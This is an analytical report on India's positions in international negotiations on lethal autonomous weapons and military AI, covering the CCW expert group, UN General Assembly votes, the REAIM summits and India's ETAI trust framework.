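# India's position on military AI in international talks, and the diplomatic role of its ETAI framework

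## Which international talks deal with military AI, and what part has India played in them?

India has taken part in international talks on autonomous weapons since they became a formal process, and an Indian diplomat chaired them in 2017 and 2018. It has held fairly steadily that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons, that people must answer for what the weapons do, and that it is too early to negotiate a treaty. India also cares a good deal about which forum handles the subject. Since October 2024 its armed forces have had a framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), for judging whether a military AI system deserves trust, and Indian diplomats now cite it abroad.

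### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is a working definition, because states have never agreed on a legal one. Military AI is a much wider field. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, training, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders, and most of that software does not fire weapons. Diplomats discuss LAWS mainly in Geneva, under a weapons treaty, and other military AI in newer forums that Just Security, an online law journal, groups under the label "AI in the military domain".

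In practice, it can be hard to separate autonomous weapons from software that advises people. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the Turkish Kargu-II drone and Israel's Gospel software together as systems with some autonomous capabilities that may already be in use. Kargu-II is a weapon, but Gospel proposes targets to Israeli officers, who are supposed to approve them, so a rule about weapons that act without people could fail to cover it.

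The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military AI as a whole. The summits take place outside the UN and have been held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). They produce non-binding declarations, which India has not joined.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention mostly provides a framework for its five protocols, which contain the restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. New rules on LAWS could become a sixth protocol, and Argentina, the Philippines and a dozen other states submitted a draft in 2023.

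CCW parties decide by consensus, so one delegation can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes how, in 2019, almost every party wanted 30 days of meetings over the next two years, but Russia alone wanted 20, citing the convention's finances. The parties settled for 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. In 2026, Russia blocked even the agenda on the opening day of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

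The consensus rule affects wording as well as timetables. Earlier reports of the talks had used the phrase "human control", but in 2019 the United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone term and succeeded, despite protests from Brazil and Costa Rica. The rule also helps states that dislike a proposal but would rather not be seen blocking it, since India, for example, does not need to object as long as Russia or the United States will.

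Talks on LAWS began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair, according to the UN's *Final report* (2017) of the following year's meeting. All CCW parties may attend the GGE, along with observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. It works by consensus and can only make recommendations. The parties make the decisions at their annual meetings and review conferences. In September 2026 the GGE reported to the UN (2026) that it had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without prejudging its nature, and in November the Review Conference left open whether future rules would be binding.

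The UN General Assembly, by contrast, has 193 members and decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions on such matters can press states to act but create no legal duties. In 2025, an Assembly resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. Whether to do so was still up to the parties in Geneva. India has opposed a parallel track in the Assembly, arguing that it would duplicate the GGE's work or produce competing rules.

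A majority of states could go further and negotiate a treaty without the CCW, as a group of states did outside the UN for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from IDSA, a New Delhi think tank funded by the defence ministry, predicts that the main military users would stay out. It warns that India would then risk exclusion from either the rule-making or the technology.

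### Treaties, declarations and national rules

A treaty, or a protocol to one, creates legal duties for the states that join. A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. Indian diplomats also use the phrase "politically binding instrument", which can mislead newcomers because no court could enforce such an instrument. National rules bind a government's own forces, and that government can rewrite them.

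The argument for starting with a declaration is that more states will sign it than a treaty, including those that build the weapons. The Carnegie Endowment cites outer space, where a 1963 General Assembly declaration prepared the way for the 1967 treaty. But a declaration may also take the place of a treaty. The outer space example shows that a declaration can lead to a treaty, but not that states which resist a LAWS treaty today would later accept one.

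Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. India has not joined the protocol. In 2019, many delegations saw these reviews as a good way to keep lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) within the law. Austria replied that each state conducts the reviews at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build an international standard. ETAI is also a national framework, so Austria's objection applies equally to it.

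### Three camps

Every camp starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war. IHL requires those who plan an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). A commander who launches a weapon that will pick its own target hours later still has these duties. Delegations disagree about whether the current rules make clear enough how the commander must meet them.

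The largest camp wants a new treaty. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in this camp, and a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) put the number at around 100. IDSA counts only about 30 states, but its list covers those that want a complete ban, and a state can want a binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and only regulates others.

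A second group wants regulation but is less committed to a particular legal form. Its best-known proposal is a two-tier scheme that France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European states put forward in 2022. It would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and place conditions on the rest.

Russia and the United States are the most prominent of those who think existing law suffices. Reuters (2026) reported that both still opposed new binding instruments on that ground in March 2026. They reason that IHL already covers every weapon, whatever its technology. They have also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so help armies obey the law. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan have argued the reverse, Brazil because it thinks autonomous weapons would weaken the idea that a person is responsible for a decision to use force.

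These camps overlap. IDSA puts the United States and India in the regulation group but notes that both lean towards the view that existing law is enough. That seems about right for India, which would accept a political declaration but says that a treaty is premature.

### An Indian chair

Gill, a career diplomat, was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had previously run the foreign ministry's disarmament division. Writing in The Wire just after the appointment, Arun Mohan Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributed the choice to India's credibility as a CCW party, its predictable position on disarmament, and the absence of objections from the five permanent members of the Security Council. India also stood somewhat apart from both Egypt, Mexico, Cuba and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, and the United States and Russia, which were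 already testing such systems. Sukumar added that officials in New Delhi had barely discussed AI in warfare, and that India would have to work out its own view while mediating between those of other countries.

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* summarises several points in the GGE's 2017 report that India still makes: IHL applies fully to LAWS, states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and the talks should not hamper civilian research.

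At the April session the following year, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Austria, Brazil and Chile still proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to ICT4Peace (2018), a Swiss foundation that attended, the August session overran by eight hours and ended with neither a treaty mandate nor a political declaration. The GGE kept its existing mandate but agreed on a list of ten "possible guiding principles".

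Gill's most lasting personal contribution was probably a diagram. The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces the chair's "sunrise slide", which laid out the points in a weapon's life at which people can exert control:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training and command
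- use, including the power to abort
- assessment afterwards

The slide shifted the focus from whether a human must approve each shot to how control accumulates over the weapon's whole life. A note to the slide adds that national frameworks could cover every stage of that life, while international regulation might cover only some. This is close to a rationale for a framework like ETAI, which India did not have until six years later.

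Critics saw a danger in spreading control out like this. Richard Moyes warned in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, that responsibility could become so distributed across an institution that it no longer falls on anyone. Some delegations had already argued in 2018 that accountability isn't diluted because it runs through every stage. But that is an aim, and it leaves unclear whom an investigator should blame when a weapon that passed its tests kills the wrong people.

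According to IDSA, chairing the talks helped India stay among those shaping the norms without harming its security interests. India did gain standing and a text it could cite for years, and the subject stayed in the forum it prefers. It is harder to credit Gill with the absence of a treaty mandate, because five military powers had ruled one out in April and any of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule, whoever was in the chair.

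### The eleven Guiding Principles

CCW parties adopted the principles in November 2019, after Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had taken over as chair of the GGE. They stopped calling the principles "possible" and added one, (c), to the ten from Gill's time as chair. The Carnegie Endowment credits India's chairmanship with all eleven, which slightly overstates India's role.

Principle (a) affirms that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS. India cites this principle constantly. Moyes thinks it adds nothing, because no state had ever argued otherwise, and notes that it omits human rights law, which governs the use of force outside armed conflict, such as in policing. India does accept IHL, but this does not distinguish it from the other states in the talks.

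Under principle (b), humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) ties that accountability to a responsible chain of command. Moyes accepts that this is worth affirming but raises a case it does not settle, in which a commander is formally accountable for results he had little say in, because his superiors authorised the system to act with too much freedom.

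Under principle (c), human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life, depending on the operational context and what the weapon can do. The principle was added after India's term, but the idea of stages goes back to the discussions under Gill. "Human-machine interaction" became the umbrella term in the same 2019 report that dropped "human control". Moyes calls the principle a useful "placeholder". It would be hard to break, because a state that relies on thorough testing before deployment can claim to follow it, and so can a state that gives an operator a veto over every strike.

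Principles (e) to (i) cover, in order, legal review of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists, risk assessment and testing, the use of new technology to uphold IHL, and a reminder not to treat machines as people. Two of the remaining principles matter a good deal to India. Under (j), the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. IDSA supports the Indian view by citing the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids a harmful effect but does not ban lasers themselves. Moyes cites the same protocol to counter the worry behind (j), since the ban has had no visible effect on civilian technology. Both are right about the protocol, and if anything it suggests that a carefully drafted treaty could meet India's concern.

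In principle (k), the parties called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject. Moyes noticed the word "an" at the time, and the text does not rule out other venues. India, however, has maintained that the GGE is *the* appropriate forum.

The parties affirmed all this "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and they left the hardest questions open: how much human control the law requires and at which stage, whether new law is needed, and what counts as a LAWS. In March 2019 India suggested that a key characteristic of a LAWS should be the ability to learn by itself or to redefine its own mission. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. Such a definition would exclude a drone that picks its targets by fixed rules, and much of what worries the treaty camp would fall outside the talks.

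The principles also did not commit anyone to a particular change in practice. France and Germany had been calling for a political declaration, and they soon presented the same eleven principles as that declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. Moyes observed that this let them say they had kept their word without changing the content. India has since backed a political declaration based on the principles, and the same criticism will apply to that declaration unless it adds something to them.

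## What limits on autonomous weapons does India accept, and which does it resist?

India went well beyond the Guiding Principles in a working paper it gave the GGE on 16 May 2025. *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) supports a ban on using some autonomous weapons and national regulation of the others. The main difficulty is that it also narrows the range of weapons the ban or regulation would cover.

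### Two tiers and three exclusions

The ban would cover the use of fully autonomous LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. India considers a weapon fully autonomous when the human is "out of loop" while it identifies, selects and engages a target, as opposed to "in the loop" (approving each attack) or "on the loop" (watching and able to step in). The GGE would work out "appropriate regulations" on the use of all other LAWS, and each state would implement them according to its own policies and requirements. India lists testing and certification norms, automatic deactivation, operator training and exchanges of best practice as voluntary measures.

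This resembles the European two-tier scheme of 2022, but India would regulate only a weapon's use and effects, not the technology inside it, so a state could build and keep a weapon that it was forbidden to use. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft as of 18 December, states would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully.

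India would exclude weapons already in use with a person in or on the loop, uncrewed vehicles, and anything not designed for use against humans. It defends the last exclusion by arguing that the legal and ethical questions arise mainly when machines make life-and-death decisions. Sri Lanka has much the same concern but takes a stricter position. Its delegate asked for a treaty prohibiting weapons that target people directly, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September.

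### Three weapons put through India's tests

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. If an operator watches it and can call it off, the operator is on the loop, so a model already in service falls outside the framework. As India words it, that exemption does not cover a model that enters service next year. The new model may still be excluded as an uncrewed vehicle, a term that India does not define. If the makers designed it to destroy tanks, they could also argue that they did not design it for use against humans, although a tank has a crew. India does not address that case.

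A warship's missile-defence gun stays outside the framework because it shoots at objects, even if the crew sets it to fire automatically and stops watching. A gun that mistook an airliner for a missile would also be outside, so the exclusion seems harmless only as long as the gun fires only at missiles.

A fixed sentry gun that fires at people, with nobody approving or watching, is lethal, fully autonomous and designed for use against humans. Because it does not move, none of the exclusions applies. If it cannot tell a surrendering soldier from one who is fighting, India's ban should apply. If its owner can show that lawful use is possible, perhaps in a fenced strip that civilians never enter, the owner's national regulations govern it. The same gun on a tracked robot may fall outside the framework altogether as an uncrewed vehicle. India probably meant to protect ordinary drones and did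 not intend this result, but the wording does not prevent it.

The framework would clearly cover fully autonomous weapons that are built to kill people and do not count as vehicles. It might also cover new weapons supervised by an operator, depending on whether "all other LAWS" includes weapons that are not fully autonomous.

### Would the ban forbid anything new?

One objection is that India's ban would be redundant, because IHL already forbids the use of a weapon that nobody can use lawfully. The usual reply is that a written rule still helps because it settles that the category exists and gives other governments something definite to cite. The European scheme and the rolling text begin with the same kind of ban, so the objection applies to them too.

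But the reply works better for the rolling text than for India's paper. The rolling text adds a more usable test, which bars anyone from using LAWS whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit in the circumstances. It also covers manufacture and transfer. India's ban has neither feature, and because implementation is national, the state that owns a weapon would normally decide whether the ban covers it. The ban would therefore add little as law. Any real restraint would have to come from the regulations on the remaining LAWS, and apart from its list of voluntary measures, India hasn't said what those should contain.

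India accepts that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) need some rules of their own. Russia disagrees, and its delegate said so again at the September 2026 meeting, according to the United Nations transcript.

### A political instrument now, perhaps a binding one later

India's clearest statement on the legal form of rules for autonomous weapons is a speech of 4 March 2024, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (Ray, 2024). Ray said that India favours legally binding arms control instruments as a matter of principle, but that "much more work is required" before meaningful negotiations on one for autonomous weapons. In the meantime, India could support a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles. Ray said that armies were already using weapons with autonomous features on an unprecedented scale, and argued that any restrictions had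 to fit this "military reality" to be credible, whereas supporters of a treaty cite the use of these weapons in war as a reason to act quickly.

The statement of principle has some substance. India (2024) reminded the other CCW parties that November that it is a party to the convention and all five of its protocols, which are binding. Ray (2024) told the GGE in August that the group's priority had to be agreeing on the characteristics and definitions of LAWS.

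### Human control before the weapon is launched

The GGE's chair had tried to bridge several views with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a statement on 2 September 2025, India (2025) objected that the group had agreed to "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 without linking the two, and that delegations might read very different duties into the combination. It also asked whether "context" referred to the environment, the type of mission, the target or the weapon's capabilities. India did not reject the phrase outright, but read it as not requiring continuous human involvement while the weapon operates. On this reading, decisions during design, programming and mission planning could satisfy it.

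There is a good argument for this, since nobody can approve each shot of a missile-defence gun in the seconds available, so the crew has to exercise control beforehand. But advance decisions become less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the more its surroundings change. A planner may know that a road is empty of civilians at noon but not who will be on it at six. The December rolling text therefore called for states to limit the duration, area and number of attacks, and to keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. A decision made in advance can count as control over the attack if such limits are tight, but without them India's reading would let a state claim control over a strike that nobody foresaw.

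The reading is also hard to reconcile with another part of the working paper, in which India places ultimate responsibility on the human operator or user and asks the GGE not to prejudge discussions elsewhere about state responsibility. The result could be the case Moyes raised, in which a person is accountable for decisions others made.

Türkiye, like India, resisted a duty of constant supervision. In September 2026 it stated for the record that it did not read "control and human judgment" as requiring constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's last day. Italy described the agreed text as covering control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which probably leaves room for India's interpretation.

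### From no to yes in New York

India's votes in the General Assembly changed faster than its statements in Geneva. The Assembly's First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. In 2023 the committee approved the text on autonomous weapons that became resolution 78/241 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India voted against it, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The text was mild, stressing the urgency of the subject and asking the Secretary-General to gather states' views in a report. In the full Assembly 152 states voted for it, according to Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024).

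The next year's text, which became resolution 79/62, added two days of consultations in New York, open to all UN members. The First Committee approved it by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 166 states supported it in the full Assembly. India abstained. It repeated its usual objection to parallel processes and voted against two preamble paragraphs, one for introducing contentious concepts beyond LAWS and the other for mentioning human rights and criminal law (India, 2024).

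India's vote was softer even though this text did more, which suggests that its position had moved a little. But the text had also changed. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few highly militarised states had forced the sponsors to narrow it.

In 2025 India voted for resolution 80/57, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns, repeated that the CCW was the right forum, and abstained on a paragraph about human rights law. The sponsors had met India's main complaint by asking the CCW's parties to finish the work in Geneva. India accepted a resolution that referred to "future negotiation", which it could have opposed as premature. The sponsors probably conceded more than India did.

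On 29 October 2026 the First Committee adopted firmer wording, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. India is not among them, but it could have supported the text, abstained or not voted.

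### The agreed elements of September 2026

The GGE had finished its report before that vote. It is dated Friday 4 September, but delegates stopped the clock that evening and reached consensus early on Saturday. The report contains elements of a possible instrument, including the characterisation of LAWS that India had wanted for years.

This characterisation differed from India's. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose, which is also the basis of India's test of whether a weapon was "designed for use against humans". In den Bosch also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one formation of vehicles, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. On this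 reading, the missile-defence gun has to be considered again, because it chooses among incoming missiles. So does the loitering munition, if it can pick and strike a target from a class without its operator.

India still joined the consensus and, the following week, called the elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation". It gave up little, because the elements create no legal duties and the characterisation leaves states free to reach other understandings later, so India can raise its exclusions again. Other delegations also had to leave things out. France listed legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters among the subjects still missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

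At the same meeting, India asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and give the GGE "sufficient time" to "continue deliberations". It also wanted a forum to discuss how states were applying the elements and the Guiding Principles at home. Austria said another deliberative mandate would solve nothing and, like South Africa, asked for negotiations. India did not explicitly reject negotiations, but it asked for more discussion instead.

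One reason India gave for delaying negotiations was that the technology is evolving rapidly and rules must keep pace. This is a weak reason, because it will be just as true in five years. In 2024 Ray had made definitions the priority, and the GGE now had a working definition. India could fairly answer that the definition was provisional and that real gaps remained, and the United States also wanted more time for some of them. But India has not said how much agreement would be enough for negotiations to begin.

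### What happened at the Review Conference

Civilsdaily, a website for Indian civil service candidates, reports that before the conference Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as opponents. India's request for further deliberations gives that description some support. But India did not cast any of the five votes against in October, which suggests that it was at least a less open opponent than the other three.

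States arrived with two proposals for a binding protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with LAWS, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

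The conference opened on 16 November and ran over into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the wording changed over the last night from a "protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then to "an instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference's president told AFP that they have two years to do it (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), and AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the date as 2028. The states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

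India's part in this is unclear. Neither AFP nor Løvold reports anything India said at the conference, and some of the drafting took place behind closed doors. The outcome suits several of India's stated preferences, since the work stays in the CCW, proceeds by consensus and may end in a political instrument. But neither that nor the conduct of Russia and the United States shows that India pressed for the weaker wording. In one respect the states went further than India had asked in September, because they now have to produce an instrument by a set date.

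### Why India holds back

Officially, India speaks of "differing security realities" and of balancing military necessity with humanitarian concerns. Neither the working paper nor Ray's two speeches mention China or Pakistan. India probably has them in mind, though this is an inference, because both are nuclear-armed neighbours with which it has fought wars and still disputes borders. Limits on autonomy are also hard to verify, since a software update might allow a supervised drone to operate without supervision. India could fear that it would comply with a treaty while a rival secretly violated it.

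This explains India's attachment to the CCW better than its reluctance to negotiate there. The CCW's consensus rule would let India block a protocol that put it at a disadvantage. A treaty made elsewhere without China would be worse for India. Pakistan has called for a ban, and India may suspect that Pakistan mainly wants to restrain a richer neighbour. But a protocol that both joined would restrain Pakistan too.

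The landmine ban is probably the most useful precedent, because India has explained its position on it. In 2024 and 2025 it abstained on the Assembly's resolutions supporting the ban, citing the defence needs of states with long borders. It supports the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, and says this will be easier once other technologies can do the same defensive job at a reasonable cost. It follows the CCW's protocol on mines and has stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find. So India has accepted binding restrictions on a weapon while refusing to give it up, and its two tiers for LAWS follow the same pattern.

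The way the landmine ban came about may also worry New Delhi. States that found the CCW's 1996 rules on mines too weak wrote their own treaty outside it. If a draft on LAWS failed in Geneva, states could take it outside the CCW too. Ray warned in March 2024 against using the GGE's proceedings as groundwork for parallel sets of rules, which is consistent with this worry, although he did not mention landmines.

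An Indian official might draw a different lesson from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that early rules favour whoever is already ahead. The treaty recognises only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India tested in 1974, never joined, and faced restrictions on nuclear trade for decades. But a protocol on LAWS need not divide states into two classes, and this time India is taking part in the talks while others write the text.

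India openly cites access to technology as a reason for its resistance. Ray told the GGE that emerging technologies reduce poverty, especially in developing countries, and that states should not stigmatise them. Much of the software and hardware in an autonomous weapon also has civilian uses, so a broad ban could hinder trade in both. But a binding rule need not restrict the technology, as the protocol on blinding lasers suggests, and India wants rules only on use.

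A bolder approach could serve India's interests. IDSA worries that India will be left out of the rule-making, and wants compliance with IHL alongside technological independence and defence readiness. India could make being left out less likely by offering its two tiers as the draft of a binding protocol. It would keep its veto and could bargain over the protocol's exclusions, but it would have to define an uncrewed vehicle, say whether a tank crew counts as "humans", and face a majority that wants to cover far more weapons.

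## Why has India stayed out of the REAIM declarations?

India has not endorsed any of the three declarations from the REAIM summits, even though none is legally binding and India says it could accept a political declaration on LAWS. It seems never to have given a public reason, so any explanation must rely on what Indian officials have said elsewhere and what commentators have inferred.

### Three summits and an American declaration

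The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes it as very broad and mainly concerned with encouraging more dialogue. Its substantive points were mild. According to a news report carried by WebJosh, governments affirmed that they should handle data for AI systems in line with international law and agreed that every stage of a system's development and use needs attention. RSIS counts more than 50 endorsers and WebJosh more than 60. The United States and China endorsed the text, but India, Brazil and South Africa did not.

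The Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit of September 2024, made more demands on states. They were to comply with international law, hold people responsible and accountable, make AI reliable and easier to explain, and keep an appropriate level of human involvement, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons and encouraged legal reviews of military AI. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed it, including the United States but not China, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. India and Israel attended but chose not to sign. The foundation does not say who represented India,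 so it is hard to tell how seriously New Delhi took the summit.

Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its Pathways to Action set out 20 principles emphasising human responsibility for AI weapons, clear command structures, risk assessment and training, according to the news site Digital Pakistan. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed it by the close. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40 on 26 February, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names. Three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, Britain and France, are on that list, but the United States and China are not. Next IAS's *Military AI and the Urgency of Guardrails*, from a coaching company for civil service candidates, includes India among the participants that did not sign.

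The United States issued its own voluntary Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and India has not endorsed it either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sees a similarity between the American approach and India's, since India has supported a declaration on LAWS because it would lead states to write national policies and regulations. India is therefore unlikely to have stayed out because it dislikes voluntary commitments in general. But Washington drafted its declaration before inviting others to join, whereas India would help negotiate any declaration that came out of the CCW.

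### India's votes on military AI at the UN

India has been much more cooperative in the General Assembly, even though the main sponsors of the military AI resolutions there are the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM. Their first resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, called on states to address the opportunities and risks, and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. India voted for it. In 2025 India also voted for the next resolution (draft L.46, adopted as 80/58), which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

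India abstained on two paragraphs both times and gave the same reason in its explanations of vote (Permanent Mission of India, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2024 and 2025). It holds that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, including for military AI. It added that human rights law is outside the First Committee's subject matter.

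IHL and human rights law can differ on whether the same killing is lawful. Under IHL, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Human rights law normally allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life, and it requires an investigation afterwards. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that human rights protections do not simply cease in wartime, but that IHL is the test for whether a killing in combat is arbitrary. India's position is therefore open to dispute. That position could matter most for software that watches a population or proposes people to detain, because IHL regulates surveillance less than it regulates attacks.

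India also sent its views to the Secretary-General in its *UNSG Submission*, which supports collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development, deployment and use of military AI. Otherwise the submission mostly extends India's positions on LAWS to military AI as a whole, and it calls human judgement and oversight essential. Most of this is consistent with the Blueprint, so India's objections to REAIM are probably not about the main principles.

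The informal exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering devoted to military AI, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). NDTV reported that the UN's disarmament office convened them with the Netherlands and South Korea, and that India was a co-sponsor. India also held a side event there on ETAI.

In India's speech, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh warned about the growing number of "plurilateral" initiatives, which involve only a limited group of states. Singh said that these initiatives, together with the separate talks on LAWS, created a "real risk of fragmentation" and of competing rulebooks. Singh said they should "reinforce and enrich" the established multilateral processes, not replace them. Singh also asked that future rules give developing countries equitable access to AI, and acknowledged that states still disagree about which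 forum should write the rules.

The exchanges did not settle that disagreement. Klare reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The United States did not attend. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, but expect this to be difficult because of the existing patchwork of initiatives and the great powers' reluctance.

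### Does India simply prefer the UN?

Singh's warning is the closest India has come to giving an official reason for staying out of REAIM, and it is consistent with India's objection to parallel talks on LAWS. In 2024 India also voted against a resolution on regional arms control, partly because it regards conventional arms control as a global issue. It said it was open to non-binding norms on outer space if they were "universal and non-discriminatory".

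That last condition may help explain why India treats REAIM differently from a declaration on LAWS. A declaration agreed in the CCW would have the consent of Russia, China and Pakistan. The Seoul summit had five co-hosts and excluded Russia, so its text could hardly count as universal. India has close ties with Russia and may have disliked the exclusion, but this is speculation.

A preference for the UN does not fully explain India's position, because in 2024 India objected to consultations on LAWS in New York that were open to every UN member. India has a veto in the CCW, but no equivalent forum covers military AI as a whole, and on that subject India accepts the General Assembly. India also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls outside the UN, and cites its participation as proof of its commitment to transparency. Wassenaar, like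 the CCW, works by consensus. India therefore seems willing to join a smaller group when membership is useful and the other members cannot outvote it.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. When India declined the first two REAIM texts, the General Assembly had not yet adopted a resolution on military AI, so there was no UN process on the wider subject for REAIM to duplicate. India could have worried that the summits would encroach on the GGE's work on autonomous weapons, but the Call to Action was so general that this risk was fairly remote.

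By 2026 the UN alternative existed. Some observers thought it had drawn support away from the A Coruña summit, but RSIS calls this misleading because REAIM's founders had also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship is good evidence that they meant the two tracks to complement each other, but other governments may have seen them differently. A government could now show support for responsible military AI by voting at the UN without endorsing anything in A Coruña, as India did.

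### "Wait and watch"

Commentators call India's approach "wait and watch." *AI in Warfare*, published after the Seoul summit by the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, uses the phrase and describes India as a beginner in military AI. On this account, India does not want to endorse principles before it knows how its own forces will use the technology.

This is plausible for the first two summits, since a government still working out its own position has good reason to be careful about what it endorses. India launched ETAI only five weeks after Seoul, and in January 2025 the defence and foreign ministries were still holding a seminar on their approach. The seminar's concept note, printed in *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025) by MP-IDSA (the think tank called IDSA above), said that India "must debate the issue internally". On the third day, officials met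 behind closed doors to discuss, among other things, the "determinants of our position".

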